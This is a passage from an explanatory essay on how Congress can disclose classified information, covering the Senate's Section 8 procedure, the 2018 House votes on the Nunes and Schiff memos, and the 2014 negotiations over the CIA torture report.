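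The House rules are tighter for the most restricted programs. When the House Intelligence Committee shares information with members outside the committee, it is supposed to take "all necessary steps" to exclude anything about special access programs and similarly restricted work. If the executive branch asks in writing, the chair may also limit what the committee's own members see, after consulting the senior minority member. These limits can prevent a vote on disclosure, because a representative cannot request a vote on information that she does not know the committee has.

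### Has either chamber used its rule?

Published accounts disagree about how often Section 8 has been used. A 2013 McClatchy article in the Anchorage Daily News reported that nobody had used it in nearly 40 years. Just Security wrote in 2014 that it had "very rarely been invoked" and knew of no case that had reached a Senate vote. That year, Common Dreams' *Pushing Release of CIA Torture Report, Senators Threaten Use of Special Rule* claimed that the Senate had used it once, to release a document on the Bush administration's legal arguments for torturing terrorism suspects.

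The Senate must hold a closed session before it can vote under Section 8, so the record of closed sessions is a good test of whether such a vote has ever happened. The Congressional Research Service lists every closed session through 2014 with its subject, and it describes none as a referral under Section 8. Those held after May 1976 concerned matters such as weapons, treaties, Nicaragua and impeachment trials. The closest in subject was a 2005 session on Iraq war intelligence, which Democrats forced without notice. A Senate vote after 2014 would probably have been noticed, because it would have been public and the first of its kind.

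It is harder to establish whether the committee ever began the process and stopped before the Senate stage. Three episodes came fairly close.

On May 25, 1977, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence voted 9 to 8 to recommend that the Senate disclose total spending on national foreign intelligence, which the government then kept secret. The committee's *Whether Disclosure of Funds for the Intelligence Activities of the United States* (1977) presents the recommendation as the result of a study required by section 13 of Resolution 400. The committee was advising the Senate to publish the figure, not using Section 8 to ask it to overrule a president who had formally objected. The Senate's only closed session that year was about neutron bombs.

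The figure stayed secret for decades. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*, Congress twice passed legislation stating that the total should be public, yet both chambers also voted several times against publishing it. The Senate committee tried again in 1991, voting 10 to 5 to begin disclosing the president's request, the amount Congress authorized and the amount spent. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Votes to Disclose Spending on Intelligence* (1991) reported that the proposal could take effect the following year.

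Congress settled the matter by statute in 2007. The Senate approved the bill 85 to 8 and the House 371 to 40, according to the National Coalition for History. The law required the director of national intelligence to publish the total each year, starting with fiscal year 2007. Legislation was slow, but it produced regular disclosure by the executive branch, whereas a successful Section 8 vote would have released only the figures the committee had at the time.

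In July 2003 Graham asked the committee to release parts of the congressional report on the September 11 attacks that the Bush administration wanted to keep classified, including a section on the support the hijackers had received inside the United States. The Anchorage Daily News reports that the chairman, Pat Roberts, and the senior Democrat, Jay Rockefeller, refused in September without a committee vote. They wrote that releasing more could harm current counterterrorism work.

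Graham had stopped chairing the committee that January, and only a current member can force a vote under Section 8. His letter therefore shows that a senator asked for disclosure, but it is poor evidence that anyone formally started the process. Graham also said the committee had never voted to declassify information while he was chairman.

In September 2006 the committee released two reports on prewar intelligence about Iraq. The executive branch had blacked out some passages, and a bipartisan majority of the committee wrote that the decision to classify some of the findings was "without justification". One disputed passage discussed a CIA document about an alleged meeting in Prague between Mohamed Atta, one of the September 11 hijackers, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The public part of the report concluded that no such meeting took place.

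Several senators suspected that the secrecy protected officials more than it protected intelligence sources. Aftergood (2006) quotes Senator Ron Wyden's concern that officials may have classified information "to shield individuals from accountability". Rockefeller told the Senate that the three blacked-out pages would embarrass the White House.

Section 8 was meant for this sort of disagreement, but the committee published the reports with the passages still blacked out. Harry Reid, the Senate's Democratic leader, then proposed an amendment to a pending bill that would release the pages on the alleged meeting, except for anything about sources and methods. In a letter of September 13, printed in the Congressional Record (2006), he acknowledged that Resolution 400 had its own procedure, and wrote as though nobody had started it, but said that it would probably run past the Senate's planned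 adjournment.

Reid was right that the procedure could be slow. If the committee had voted and notified the president on the day of Reid's letter, and the president had used all five days, the Senate could have put off its vote until October 2, even if it sat every weekday. The party leaders could have agreed to shorten this, but Reid would have needed the consent of the Republican leader, Bill Frist. It is doubtful that Reid's amendment would have been faster, because a bill normally needs the House's approval and the president's signature.

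None of these episodes supports the claim in Common Dreams. The article gives no date, vote count or source, and it quotes a passage about ethics investigations in place of the disclosure rule. It also calls the document "now-declassified", which suggests the executive branch may have released it in the ordinary way. The committee may have started the Section 8 process and dropped it when the administration gave in, which would not have required a closed session. But the available evidence favors the simpler account that senators sometimes threatened to use Section 8, as they did over the CIA torture report in 2014, and then negotiated.

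The full House has a similar record. It held closed sessions in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 2008 on the Panama Canal, Nicaragua (twice) and electronic surveillance, and the Congressional Research Service does not describe any of them as a referral under clause 11(g). The House Intelligence Committee did use the earlier stages of the rule in 2018, when it voted to release two rival memos about surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser.

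## What did the House votes on the Nunes and Schiff memos show in 2018?

In early 2018 the House Intelligence Committee voted to release two classified memos. Staff for the chairman, Devin Nunes, a California Republican, wrote the first, and Democrats led by Adam Schiff, also of California, wrote the second to rebut it. After the first vote, the Federation of American Scientists noted that nobody had successfully used House Rule X, clause 11(g) before. But President Donald Trump wanted the Nunes memo published, so that vote did not test whether Congress could publish a secret against a president's wishes.

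### What the memos disputed

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government monitor a suspected foreign agent inside the United States if a secret court finds probable cause. On October 21, 2016, the court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former volunteer adviser to Trump's presidential campaign. It renewed the order three times.

The applications relied partly on the Steele dossier, a set of reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. The Democratic National Committee and Hillary Clinton's campaign had paid for his research through a law firm. In the Nunes memo, which the White House (2018) attached to a letter of February 2, Republicans complained that none of the applications disclosed this to the court. They called the dossier an "essential part" of the case against Page.

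Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee replied in *Correcting the Record* (HPSCI Minority, 2018) that the Justice Department had made "only narrow use" of Steele's material. They also quoted a passage in which the department told the court that the person who hired Steele was probably looking for information to discredit Trump's campaign.

### Two memos and five weeks of votes

On January 18 the committee's Republicans voted to let every House member read the Nunes memo. Six days later the Department of Justice (2018) wrote to Nunes that publishing it would be "extraordinarily reckless" unless the department and the FBI could review it first. The department had let only one member from each party and a few staff read the source documents. Trey Gowdy of South Carolina had read them for the Republicans and Schiff for the Democrats. The other members, including Nunes, would vote on a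 summary of documents they had not seen.

Nunes let the FBI director, Christopher Wray, read the memo on Sunday, January 28. The committee met the next evening. Schiff described the votes to reporters afterwards, in the House Intelligence Committee's *Rep. Schiff Availability After Vote to Release Nunes Memo* (2018):

- The committee agreed to let all House members read the Democratic memo.
- It rejected Schiff's motion to have the FBI and the Justice Department brief the whole House in secret before either memo came out.
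- It refused, on party lines, to release the two memos together.
- It voted on party lines to release the Nunes memo, and on party lines not to release the Democratic one.

On January 31 the FBI publicly objected, citing "grave concerns about material omissions of fact that fundamentally impact the memo's accuracy", according to PBS's *FBI has ‘grave concerns’ about releasing Russia memo* (2018). Hours earlier, Trump had told a Republican lawmaker that he was "100 percent" in favor of releasing the memo. He declassified the whole memo on February 2, and the committee published it that day.

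The committee took up the Democratic memo again on February 5 and voted 21 to 0 to release it (House Intelligence Committee, *Business Meeting*, 2018). This time the president did not approve the release. In a February 9 letter, the White House (2018) told Nunes that Trump was "inclined to declassify" the memo but was "unable to do so at this time" because of sensitive passages that the Justice Department and the FBI had marked. The White House invited the committee to revise the memo with the Justice Department's help. The memo came out on February 24 with many passages blacked out.

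### How much of the rule the votes tested

Trump acted on the Nunes memo on the fourth of the five days allowed for an objection. If he had let the five days run out, the committee could have published the memo on its own authority, which would have set a precedent.

The president's lawyer, Donald McGahn, also avoided conceding that the committee could have published the memo without the president. He wrote that "unilateral action" by Congress to release classified information was extremely rare and raised "significant separation of powers concerns", so he would interpret the committee's vote as a request for declassification. But the committee had voted to disclose the memo, and clause 11(g) does not require it to request anything. In McGahn's examples of past cooperation, such as the Senate Intelligence Committee's decision in 2014 to send parts of its CIA report to President Obama, Congress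 had actually requested declassification.

That reinterpretation made no practical difference on February 2, when the committee's majority and the president wanted the same thing. It mattered more a week later, when McGahn, not Trump, signed the letter returning the Democratic memo and again treated the vote as a request that the president could decline for the time being. The letter contained neither the personal objection nor the certification that clause 11(g) requires. On a literal reading of the clause, the president had not objected, and the committee could have published the full Democratic memo once the five days ran out at the end of February 10.

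Nobody on the committee seems to have wanted to take the dispute to the full House. Nunes had said on February 5 that he was voting to release the memo because he was confident the executive branch's review would deal with classified material. Schiff had already sent the memo to the Justice Department and the FBI and asked them to mark anything that needed to be redacted. The dispute ended in ordinary bargaining over redactions.

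On February 6, the Democratic leader, Nancy Pelosi, offered a House resolution accusing Nunes of breaking clause 11(g), printed in the Congressional Record as *Raising a Question of the Privileges of the House* (2018). She claimed that he had sent the president a version of the memo with "material changes" from the one the committee approved, without holding another vote.

The presiding officer ruled the resolution out of order because it also urged the House to act on the Democratic memo. Pelosi appealed, but the House set her appeal aside by 236 votes to 190, so it never decided whether a committee must vote again when someone edits the text. The rule refers to disclosing "information", so a second vote may not be needed if the new wording reveals nothing new, but one is surely needed if the edit adds a secret. Otherwise the committee would be publishing something it had never voted on.

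### The objection from selective release

The episode gave opponents of the disclosure power a good argument, which is that a committee majority can publish the secrets that help its party and withhold the rest. Schiff said the Republicans' aim was to "set a certain narrative for a week or so" before the public saw the other side. The Federation of American Scientists, which generally favors more openness, took the refusal to release both memos as a sign of bad faith. It pointed out that in 2014 Senate Democrats published a harsh Republican rebuttal alongside their findings on CIA interrogation.

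The president's preferences widened the gap between the parties. Trump released the Nunes memo, which criticized the FBI, despite the FBI's public objection, but held back the Schiff memo, which defended the FBI, because the FBI and the Justice Department had concerns. McGahn wrote that the department and the intelligence director's office had also helped review the Nunes memo. Schiff told the committee that Trump had promised to release the Nunes memo "sight unseen".

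The two memos differed in how much they revealed. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, said four passages in the Democratic memo worried him. One gave the location of a meeting with a source abroad, one referred to an independent FBI source, and two touched on the FBI's ability to intercept communications. Schiff acknowledged that the Democrats had included details that were not in the Nunes memo, because they needed them to rebut it.

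Schiff's difficulty would arise in almost any selective release. A misleading summary of secret documents can leave out the facts that would correct it, and those facts remain classified. Correcting the summary therefore requires revealing more than the first release did, which gives the president better grounds to refuse. The procedure also had no place for the FBI's complaint about the Nunes memo's accuracy, because the only test under clause 11(g) is whether disclosure would serve the public interest. The rule neither requires members to read the underlying documents before they vote nor guarantees the minority a reply.

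The House rule did not require Nunes to follow the example of the Church Committee, which had let the CIA review its draft and had won support for it from both parties.

One critic went further in Unredacted, accusing Nunes of reversing the rule's purpose. He argued that the Pike Committee had designed the rule to stop the executive branch from obstructing Congress, and that Nunes was using it to obstruct an executive agency investigating the president. This fairly describes whom the release helped. But secret surveillance of an American citizen is also the kind of activity the Pike Committee wanted Congress to be able to expose, and the rule does not depend on a chairman's motives.

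### The case for the majority

Republicans had a better defense than their critics usually admitted. Brad Wenstrup of Ohio pointed out on February 5 that the target of a surveillance application is not in court to answer it. The government therefore has a special duty to tell the judge everything relevant, including facts that weaken its case. The public cannot check whether officials have met that duty because the applications are classified, but Congress is one of the few outside bodies that can.

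Michael Turner, another Ohio Republican, said the memo was about how the FBI had used the surveillance law and took no position on whether Page deserved investigation. He wanted a public debate on whether material paid for by a political campaign should ever serve as evidence in the secret court. Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, answered that unbiased informants hardly exist and that judges know how to weigh biased ones. This was a useful public argument that could hardly have taken place while both memos were secret.

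The majority could also defend the delay on the grounds that Nunes had put both memos through the same steps. House members had eleven days to read the Nunes memo before the committee voted to publish it, and seven days to read the Democratic one. That does not explain why the committee refused to wait a week and publish them together. Nothing in the Nunes memo was urgent, since the court's last order for the surveillance of Page had expired the previous September.

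Turner claimed that the release had put no sources or methods at risk, and Hurd said that everything in the Nunes memo was already public. Three days after the release, it was too early to know whether it had done harm. Eric Swalwell, a California Democrat, replied that the memo had officially confirmed Steele as an FBI source, which the Justice Department would not normally do even after newspapers had reported it. Schiff feared that this would discourage future informants, a harm that is plausible but very hard to measure.

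### How well the memos informed the public

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, published a review of the Page applications. His office had examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. Readers can check the main claims in both memos against his findings.

| Question | Nunes memo | Democratic memo | Inspector general |
|---|---|---|---|
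| Did Steele's reports start the FBI's Russia investigation? | No, information about another adviser, George Papadopoulos, did | No, they reached the investigators seven weeks later | No, and the FBI had an adequate basis to open it |
| How much did the first Page application depend on Steele? | He was essential | The department made narrow use of him | He was central and essential to the decision to apply |
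| Had the FBI corroborated Steele's claims about Page? | Corroboration was in its "infancy" at first | Several independent sources later supported them | It never corroborated the specific claims it used |
| Did the court know who was behind his research? | It did not hear of the Democratic funding | It heard of a likely political motive | The FBI failed to update the court as it learned more |
| Did officials leave out important facts? | Yes | No | Yes, with at least 17 significant errors or omissions |
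| Did political bias drive the investigation? | Texts between two FBI employees showed "clear bias" | The texts were irrelevant to the applications | He found no evidence that bias affected the decision to open it |

The Nunes memo proved more accurate than the Schiff memo on its main subject, the honesty of the applications. Democrats had wrongly assured the public that officials did not "omit material information". The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two of the four applications had not established probable cause. But Republicans had also used the Nunes memo to cast doubt on the whole Russia investigation, and Horowitz's findings did not support that. Trump claimed the day after the memo's release that it "totally vindicates" him, but the memo could not show that.

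Both memos omitted two of the worst failures that Horowitz found. Page had earlier given another American agency information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers, and the FBI did not tell the court. The FBI also interviewed Steele's main source in January 2017. That source's account cast serious doubt on Steele's reports, but the FBI obtained two more renewals without making a proper correction.

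In January 2018 the FBI complained of "material omissions of fact" in the Nunes memo, but its own warrant applications turned out to have the same fault. If the committee had simply deferred to the FBI, the public would have understood the warrants less well. But almost none of the committee's members had read the applications, so they were poorly placed to improve on the FBI's account.

The Justice Department had suggested in its letter of January 24 that the committee instead give the memo to Horowitz and let him investigate. Schiff made a similar point on February 5. Horowitz announced his review that March, after requests from the attorney general and members of Congress, so the publicity may have helped prompt it. The review produced a far more reliable account than either memo, but it took 21 months.

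At the February 5 meeting, André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, asked Nunes whether the committee would now use clause 11(g) regularly. Nunes replied that he had no plans to use it again.

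## Why did the Senate negotiate over the CIA torture report instead of using its own procedure?

In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee wanted to publish the summary of its report on the CIA's secret prisons. The Obama administration blacked out passages that the committee's chairman, the California Democrat Dianne Feinstein, considered essential. The Senate's own procedure, Section 8, covers this kind of disagreement, but the committee instead bargained with the White House for four months. It recovered about half of the missing text and published the version the administration had cleared. The most likely reasons are that a Section 8 vote looked hard to win and that President Obama wanted some version of the report to come out.

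### What the committee had found

The inquiry began after the New York Times reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of two prisoners' interrogations. Jay Rockefeller, who then chaired the committee, sent staff to read the agency's cables about the same sessions, and the cables described far more brutal treatment than the CIA's director had. On March 11, 2009, the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole program.

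Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee had known about the harsh interrogations for less than three years, because the CIA had briefed only the chairman and vice chairman before September 2006. Jay Rockefeller, then the vice chairman, recalled that after one early briefing, officials told him and the chairman, Pat Roberts, not to discuss it with each other on the drive back.

Reid (2014) told the Senate in *CIA Oversight Report* that committee staff had reviewed more than 6 million pages of documents. They wrote a report of about 6,700 pages and a summary of about 500. The committee examined 20 cases in which the CIA claimed that harsh interrogation had produced intelligence it could not have obtained otherwise, and concluded that none of the claims held up. It counted at least 119 prisoners, of whom at least 26 did not meet the agency's own standard for detention.

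Saxby Chambliss of Georgia, the senior Republican on the committee when the report was released, had cast the only vote against starting the investigation. He argued that the interrogations had stopped terrorist attacks, and he complained that the investigators had interviewed nobody. Feinstein answered that a criminal investigation had made CIA officers unavailable for interviews, so her staff had relied on records of interviews by the CIA's inspector general. Chambliss had a fair point about method, because interviews would have let the investigators ask follow-up questions. But new interviews would not have removed the contradictions the committee found between the CIA's public claims and its own records.

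### Two votes, neither of them under Section 8

The committee approved the full report on December 13, 2012, by 9 votes to 6, with Olympia Snowe, a Maine Republican, voting in favor. Feinstein sent it to the president and asked for comments before any release. The CIA took six months to reply, and the committee then revised the text.

Obama had ended the program when he took office, and on March 12, 2014, he said publicly that he was "absolutely committed to declassifying that report" once the committee had finished it, according to Human Rights First's *Pressure Mounts to Declassify the Senate Torture Report*. On April 3, the committee voted to send him the summary and findings for declassification by the executive branch, but it did not ask him to declassify the full report.

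Committee staff said the April vote was 11 to 3 and confirmed that the committee had not invoked Section 8, according to Point of Order's *SSCI's Approach to Releasing its Classified Report Weakens the Senate's Prerogatives*. Feinstein later told the Senate that the vote was 12 to 3. The committee had 15 members, so her count may include someone who missed the meeting.

Feinstein announced that the committee had voted to "declassify" the report, which it had no power to do. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Statement on the Senate Intelligence Committee's Vote* (2014) more accurately described a vote "to begin the process of declassifying the findings". Under Section 8, Obama would have had five days to object, but the April motion set no deadline, and the administration took almost four months.

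### What the redactions did

The administration returned the summary on August 1. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that it had declassified more than 85 percent of the text and that half of the redactions were in footnotes. The law professor Marty Lederman estimated in Just Security that the redacted text could come to more than 70 pages. The redactions in footnotes still mattered, because the committee had put the evidence for its conclusions there.

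Feinstein could have published this version at once, but on August 5 she refused, saying the redactions "eliminate or obscure key facts that support the report's findings and conclusions". According to The Nation's *Senators to Obama*, Carl Levin of Michigan had found redactions of information that was already public, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico compared the summary to a novel with 15 percent of the words missing.

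The longest argument was over pseudonyms. The committee had replaced CIA officers' real names with pseudonyms, and the administration blacked those out too. A pseudonym lets readers see that the officer who ran one interrogation also supervised another, or later assured Congress that nothing was wrong. Without pseudonyms, readers can learn that abuses happened but not whether the same few people were responsible.

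The CIA replied that readers could identify the officers even from pseudonyms. This worry was reasonable, because a pseudonym connects one person's postings and dates, which helps both honest readers and anyone trying to identify that person. The committee could have reduced some of the risk by using pseudonyms only for senior officials or by making dates less precise, but neither side compromised for months. Common Dreams (2014) describes a meeting that November at which senators told Denis McDonough, the White House chief of staff, that he was siding with the CIA. The meeting ended without agreement.

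The CIA mostly won this argument. The published summary has pseudonyms for the two contractors who designed the interrogations, "Swigert" and "Dunbar", and code names for the prisons. But on the day of the release, Rockefeller still complained about the redaction of fake names and called it unprecedented. Feinstein told the Senate that the redactions limited what she could say about the CIA's choice of personnel. She added that some officers had histories of violence and abusive treatment of others.

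In 1975 the Church Committee listened to the CIA's objections and then decided for itself which names to print, whereas in 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee made its case and the administration decided. Rockefeller said the White House had sometimes even asked the committee to remove the marks showing that something was missing, so that readers would not know anything had been taken out.

### Four months of bargaining

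The committee and the CIA were already on bad terms. Earlier in 2014 the CIA had secretly searched computer files used by committee staff to see whether they had an internal CIA review that supported some of their conclusions. The agency also asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against the staff. In July the department declined to pursue either side.

The search affected the negotiations mainly by making the committee less willing to let the CIA decide what should stay secret. Congressional aides told Klapper and Braun of the Associated Press that the committee wanted the White House to supervise the review, partly because former members of the interrogation unit might otherwise take part. The White House gave the CIA the leading role anyway, according to The Guardian's *Senators consider obscure rule in CIA torture report declassification debate*, but Clapper said that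 his own office had led the review. On either account, the CIA helped choose which parts of the findings about its own conduct the public would see.

Two Democrats on the committee raised the possibility of using Section 8. Wyden had explained the procedure to reporters in October 2013. On July 24, 2014, he said he was discussing it with colleagues "in order to move this along if we have to" (Roll Call's *Wyden Ponders Release of CIA Torture Report Without White House Consent* (2014)). Four days later, Mark Udall of Colorado said the committee "must seriously consider its other option" if the redactions seemed designed to obscure the findings and the White House would not negotiate.

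The White House did negotiate. On December 8 its counsel, Neil Eggleston, sent Feinstein a version that was more than 93 percent declassified and wrote that the two sides had worked through over 400 of the committee's requests. Udall (2014), in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, said the committee had reduced "400 instances of unnecessary redactions to just a few".

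Udall's figure makes the result sound more complete than it was. The redacted share of the text fell from about 15 percent in August to about 7 percent in December, so roughly half of the redacted text remained hidden. Either the committee had never contested much of that text, or a few of the remaining disputes covered long passages. Wyden's judgment was more modest and probably fairer. He thought some redactions were unnecessary but said readers could still learn what had happened and how.

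A last attempt at delay came on December 5. According to HuffPost's *Lawmakers Insist On Release Of CIA Torture Report, Despite Administration's Objections* (2014), Bloomberg reported that Secretary of State John Kerry had called Feinstein that day and asked her to consider the timing, because publication might endanger Americans abroad. The State Department reportedly denied this account. Wyden said again that the Senate should be willing to act alone.

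Feinstein published the summary on December 9. She told the Senate that there might never be a right time to release it. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, called the release reckless. Republicans were about to take control of the Senate, so a delay of a few weeks could have prevented publication.

### What happened to the full report

Feinstein told the Senate the full report could be released later "if necessary". In the meantime, she sent it to eight federal agencies and asked them to add it to their records, according to Unredacted's *Now Is the Time for Archivist of the US to Call the* (2017). She hoped officials would read it and avoid repeating the program. Distributing it also kept the next chairman from locking away every copy.

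In January 2015 the next chairman, Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, asked Obama to return all the copies. He was reportedly worried about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies but does not apply to Congress. A court might have ordered the report's release under the act if it had become an agency record rather than remaining a congressional one.

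The Obama administration kept the copies, at least until the courts ruled, but hardly used them. A year after the release, government lawyers confirmed that the Justice Department had not taken its copy out of the package and that the CIA had made "very limited use" of its own, according to The Intercept's *Obama Will Preserve Senate Torture Report in His Presidential Library* (2016). The Justice Department had promised a court that it would preserve the status quo during a lawsuit, but a letter published by Above the Law pointed out that this only stopped the department from returning the report, not cleared officials from reading it. The agencies may have kept the report from the officials Feinstein had written to because they feared that using it would make it look more like their own record, and so harder to keep from the public.

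Lawsuits seeking the report failed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the CIA for the full text, and in May 2015 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the Freedom of Information Act did not cover the report because it belonged to Congress (Common Dreams (2015)). The Supreme Court declined to hear the ACLU's challenge in 2017. The head of the National Archives had legal authority to decide whether the report was a federal record but declined to do so while the litigation continued (FAS's *Archivist Won't Call "Torture Report" a Permanent Record*).

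A journalist, Shawn Musgrave, then sued the committee itself. He argued that the public's traditional right to see court records should extend to this report. On October 1, 2021, the Senate agreed without objection to have its lawyers fight the suit. In the Congressional Record's *Authorizing Representation by the Senate Legal Counsel* (2021), Majority Leader Chuck Schumer defended the Senate's right to decide which of its documents to keep confidential. Wyden, who had called for the full report's release for years, made the formal request to authorize the Senate's defense. He could consistently want the committee to publish the report and think that no court should force it to.

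Musgrave lost in 2022 and again on appeal in 2024. The appeals court held that the report was a legislative document, which the Speech or Debate Clause protects from compelled disclosure. In June 2024, Musgrave wrote in The Intercept that a law professor's separate suit was still before another appeals court.

The full report appears to still be secret in 2026. In December 2016 Obama put a copy in his presidential papers, where the CIA and the Senate cannot destroy it, but he restricted access to it for twelve years, the legal maximum. The Trump administration returned several agencies' copies to the Senate in 2017. Nobody can request Obama's copy until 2029, and even then the government could refuse to release passages that remain classified.

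Meanwhile, other evidence keeps coming out. The committee mentioned in a footnote that it had a photograph of a waterboard at a CIA prison in Afghanistan where the agency said it had never waterboarded anyone. The CIA could not explain the photograph. FBI files released in 2026 include a former CIA translator's statement that he saw a prisoner being waterboarded at that prison, according to Hindustan Times' *CIA waterboarded more 9/11 terror suspects than it admitted*. The New York Times got the files by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers the FBI's records but not the Senate's.

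The committee still has the full text and could vote to publish it under Section 8. Feinstein put off publishing it, which left the decision to future majorities. The next majority wanted the copies back, and no later majority has published the report.

### Why the committee left Section 8 alone

Lederman argued that the committee negotiated because it wanted to stay on good terms with the president. He read Section 8 as a procedure for the rare case in which the two sides cannot agree, so he thought it made sense to ask Obama first what he considered too dangerous to publish. If the committee accepted Obama's answer, nobody would have to settle who had the final say.

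The committee was in a dispute with the CIA, which had searched its files, but senators had some reason to expect the president to overrule the agency. He had banned the interrogation methods and promised to declassify the report. In July, even Udall treated Section 8 as something to consider only if the White House refused to work with the committee.

Point of Order, a blog on congressional procedure, replied that Section 8 was a way of negotiating. The committee can still make a deal after the president objects, so both sides have reasons to compromise before the matter reaches the Senate floor. The blog added that the administration had received the report in December 2012, so by April 2014 it had had 16 months to identify anything dangerous.

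The blog was right about the procedure. A vote under Section 8 in April would still have allowed talks, and it would have set a deadline for the president's answer. Requesting declassification instead made publication depend on his consent. The blog predicted in 2014 that the executive branch would later cite the request as a precedent. Donald McGahn did so in February 2018, when he treated the House committee's vote on the Nunes memo as a request to the president.

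But the blog's argument shows only that the committee gave up a useful power. To explain why, it helps to count votes.

Democrats and their allies held eight of the committee's fifteen seats, so at least three of the eleven senators who voted yes in April were Republicans. They had voted to let the administration decide what was safe to publish, and Chambliss said he had done so only "to get this behind us". He would probably not have voted to overrule the president on behalf of a report he thought was wrong. If all the Republicans had refused, one defection among the other eight would have defeated a Section 8 motion in the committee.

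A vote in the full Senate would have been harder to win. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told the Guardian that the rule did "not offer a realistic alternative", because senators were far from united on releasing the report. Democrats held the majority until January 2015, but many of them would have had to vote against a Democratic president after he had certified in writing that publication would harm the country. If the vote had failed, the committee would still have had the 85 percent that he had already cleared, but the bargaining over the rest would have ended, and later presidents could have cited a recorded vote in which the Senate sided with the executive branch, as the House had done over the Pike report.

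There is no sign that even the procedure's two supporters, Wyden and Udall, asked for a vote, though a request from either would have required the committee to hold one within five days. They may have been satisfied with the progress of the talks. They may also have expected to lose and realized that a defeat would show the White House it had nothing to fear.

Some people suspected that Feinstein was protecting Obama. A reader of the blog Point of Order suggested that Section 8 would have forced the president to say openly that he wanted parts of the report kept secret, whereas negotiation let him leave the blame with the CIA. Point of Order thought she probably wanted to avoid both putting the president on the spot and taking responsibility herself, but admitted to not knowing and complained that no reporter had asked her.

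Party loyalty may have played a part, since objecting personally would have embarrassed a president who had promised to release the report. But Democrats on the committee were willing to embarrass him in other ways. They accused his chief of staff of obstructing them, and Rockefeller criticized the White House at length on the Senate floor. Party loyalty is also a poor general explanation. In 1991, a committee with a Democratic majority voted to disclose the intelligence budget while a Republican was president, and that dispute did not reach the Senate floor under Section 8 either.

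Lederman also suggested that using Section 8 would make the executive branch less willing to share secrets. Ford made the same argument in 1975, and anyone who runs an intelligence committee probably has it in mind, because the committee will still depend on the agencies after a fight over one report ends. But none of the senators who spoke on December 9 gave this as a reason. Negotiating had not secured full access either. Rockefeller said that the White House was still withholding more than 9,000 documents.

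The committee had also prepared for this problem better than the Pike Committee had. In 2009, before the investigation began, Feinstein and the Republican vice chairman, Kit Bond, wrote that control of any reports would lie "exclusively with the Committee". Publishing the report therefore would not clearly have broken the agreement under which the committee received the documents, although the administration maintained that it had to review the report first.

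The evidence best supports two of these explanations: uncertainty about winning a floor vote and hope of a deal with a sympathetic president. They reinforce each other, because a committee that expects to lose a floor vote has good reason to accept a reasonable offer, and Obama's promise made one likely. Fear of losing access and loyalty to the president's party are plausible explanations but rest on inference.

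Doubt about winning a vote probably explains much of the procedure's longer history too, because the senators most eager to disclose are often a small minority. Rafferty (2014) quotes a Yahoo News claim that senators had taken the procedure's first steps before. If that is true, they stopped before the Senate had to vote. In 2019 Wyden vowed to use the procedure again, this time to reveal which Saudi officials had ordered the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi (Senator Ron Wyden (2019)).

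### Did the threat help?

The redacted summary arrived eight days after Wyden raised Section 8 with reporters, but the timing is weak evidence that he pressured the White House into acting. The CIA and Clapper's office had already sent their proposed redactions to the White House by then, and the Justice Department had told a court in June that the review should end by August 29.

The threat is more likely to have helped in the autumn, when the administration agreed to restore about half of the redacted text. If the talks had failed in September, the committee would have had time to vote and make Obama decide whether to object personally. Even a motion likely to fail would have drawn attention to what he was hiding. But Feinstein, who led the negotiations, does not seem to have publicly threatened to use Section 8, and Wyden and Udall did not credit the threat in their speeches on December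 9.

Other pressures were at least as strong. Obama had publicly committed to declassifying the report's findings, and Feinstein's refusal to publish the August version left him open to the charge of censoring a report on torture. Activists were also urging Udall, who lost his seat in November, to read the report into the public record before he left office.

By December, the threat to use Section 8 had little force because the Senate was running out of time. If the committee had voted on December 5, the day of Kerry's reported call, Obama could have taken the full five days to object. The Senate then could not have begun its closed session until December 17, even if it sat every weekday, unless both party leaders agreed to move faster. It planned to leave by about December 12, and the new Republican majority would take over in January. Wyden's warning that month could have worked only if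 Obama had been unwilling to object at all.

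## Can the president lawfully forbid Congress to publish classified information?

The president probably cannot lawfully forbid a chamber of Congress to publish information that it already has and that is classified in the ordinary way. But no court has decided the question, and the executive branch does not seem to have published a full legal case for such a ban. Its lawyers have mostly argued instead that the president may decide which secrets Congress receives. Their case against publication is therefore partly reconstructed from a 1998 Senate hearing, two court papers from 2014, and opinions on other subjects.

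### The executive branch's argument

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, head of the executive branch and the nation's representative abroad. The executive branch argues that these roles give him control of national security information, and its leading precedent is the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). If he alone has that control, Congress may not release the information without his consent.

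In November 1996, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, made a sweeping claim of presidential control over classified information. A CIA panel was considering whether Richard Nuccio, a State Department official who had given classified information to a member of Congress, should have access to sensitive intelligence. Christopher Schroeder, the office's acting head, wrote in *Access to Classified Information* (1996) that the president must have "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over the collection, retention and sharing of such information within the executive branch. He concluded that Congress could not give junior officials a right to pass it to members without permission.

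Schroeder was quoting a brief that the government had filed in the Supreme Court in 1989. In the same litigation, the Justice Department described three presidential powers over who gets access to information: to classify it, to decide who is trustworthy enough to see it, and to decide whether that person needs a particular item.

The Senate challenged this view in 1997, when it voted 98 to 1 for a bill requiring the president to tell intelligence employees that they could bring Congress classified evidence of wrongdoing. The administration called the provision, Section 306, unconstitutional, and House and Senate negotiators reduced it to a statement of opinion. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence then held two hearings, published as *Disclosure of Classified Information to Congress* (1998).

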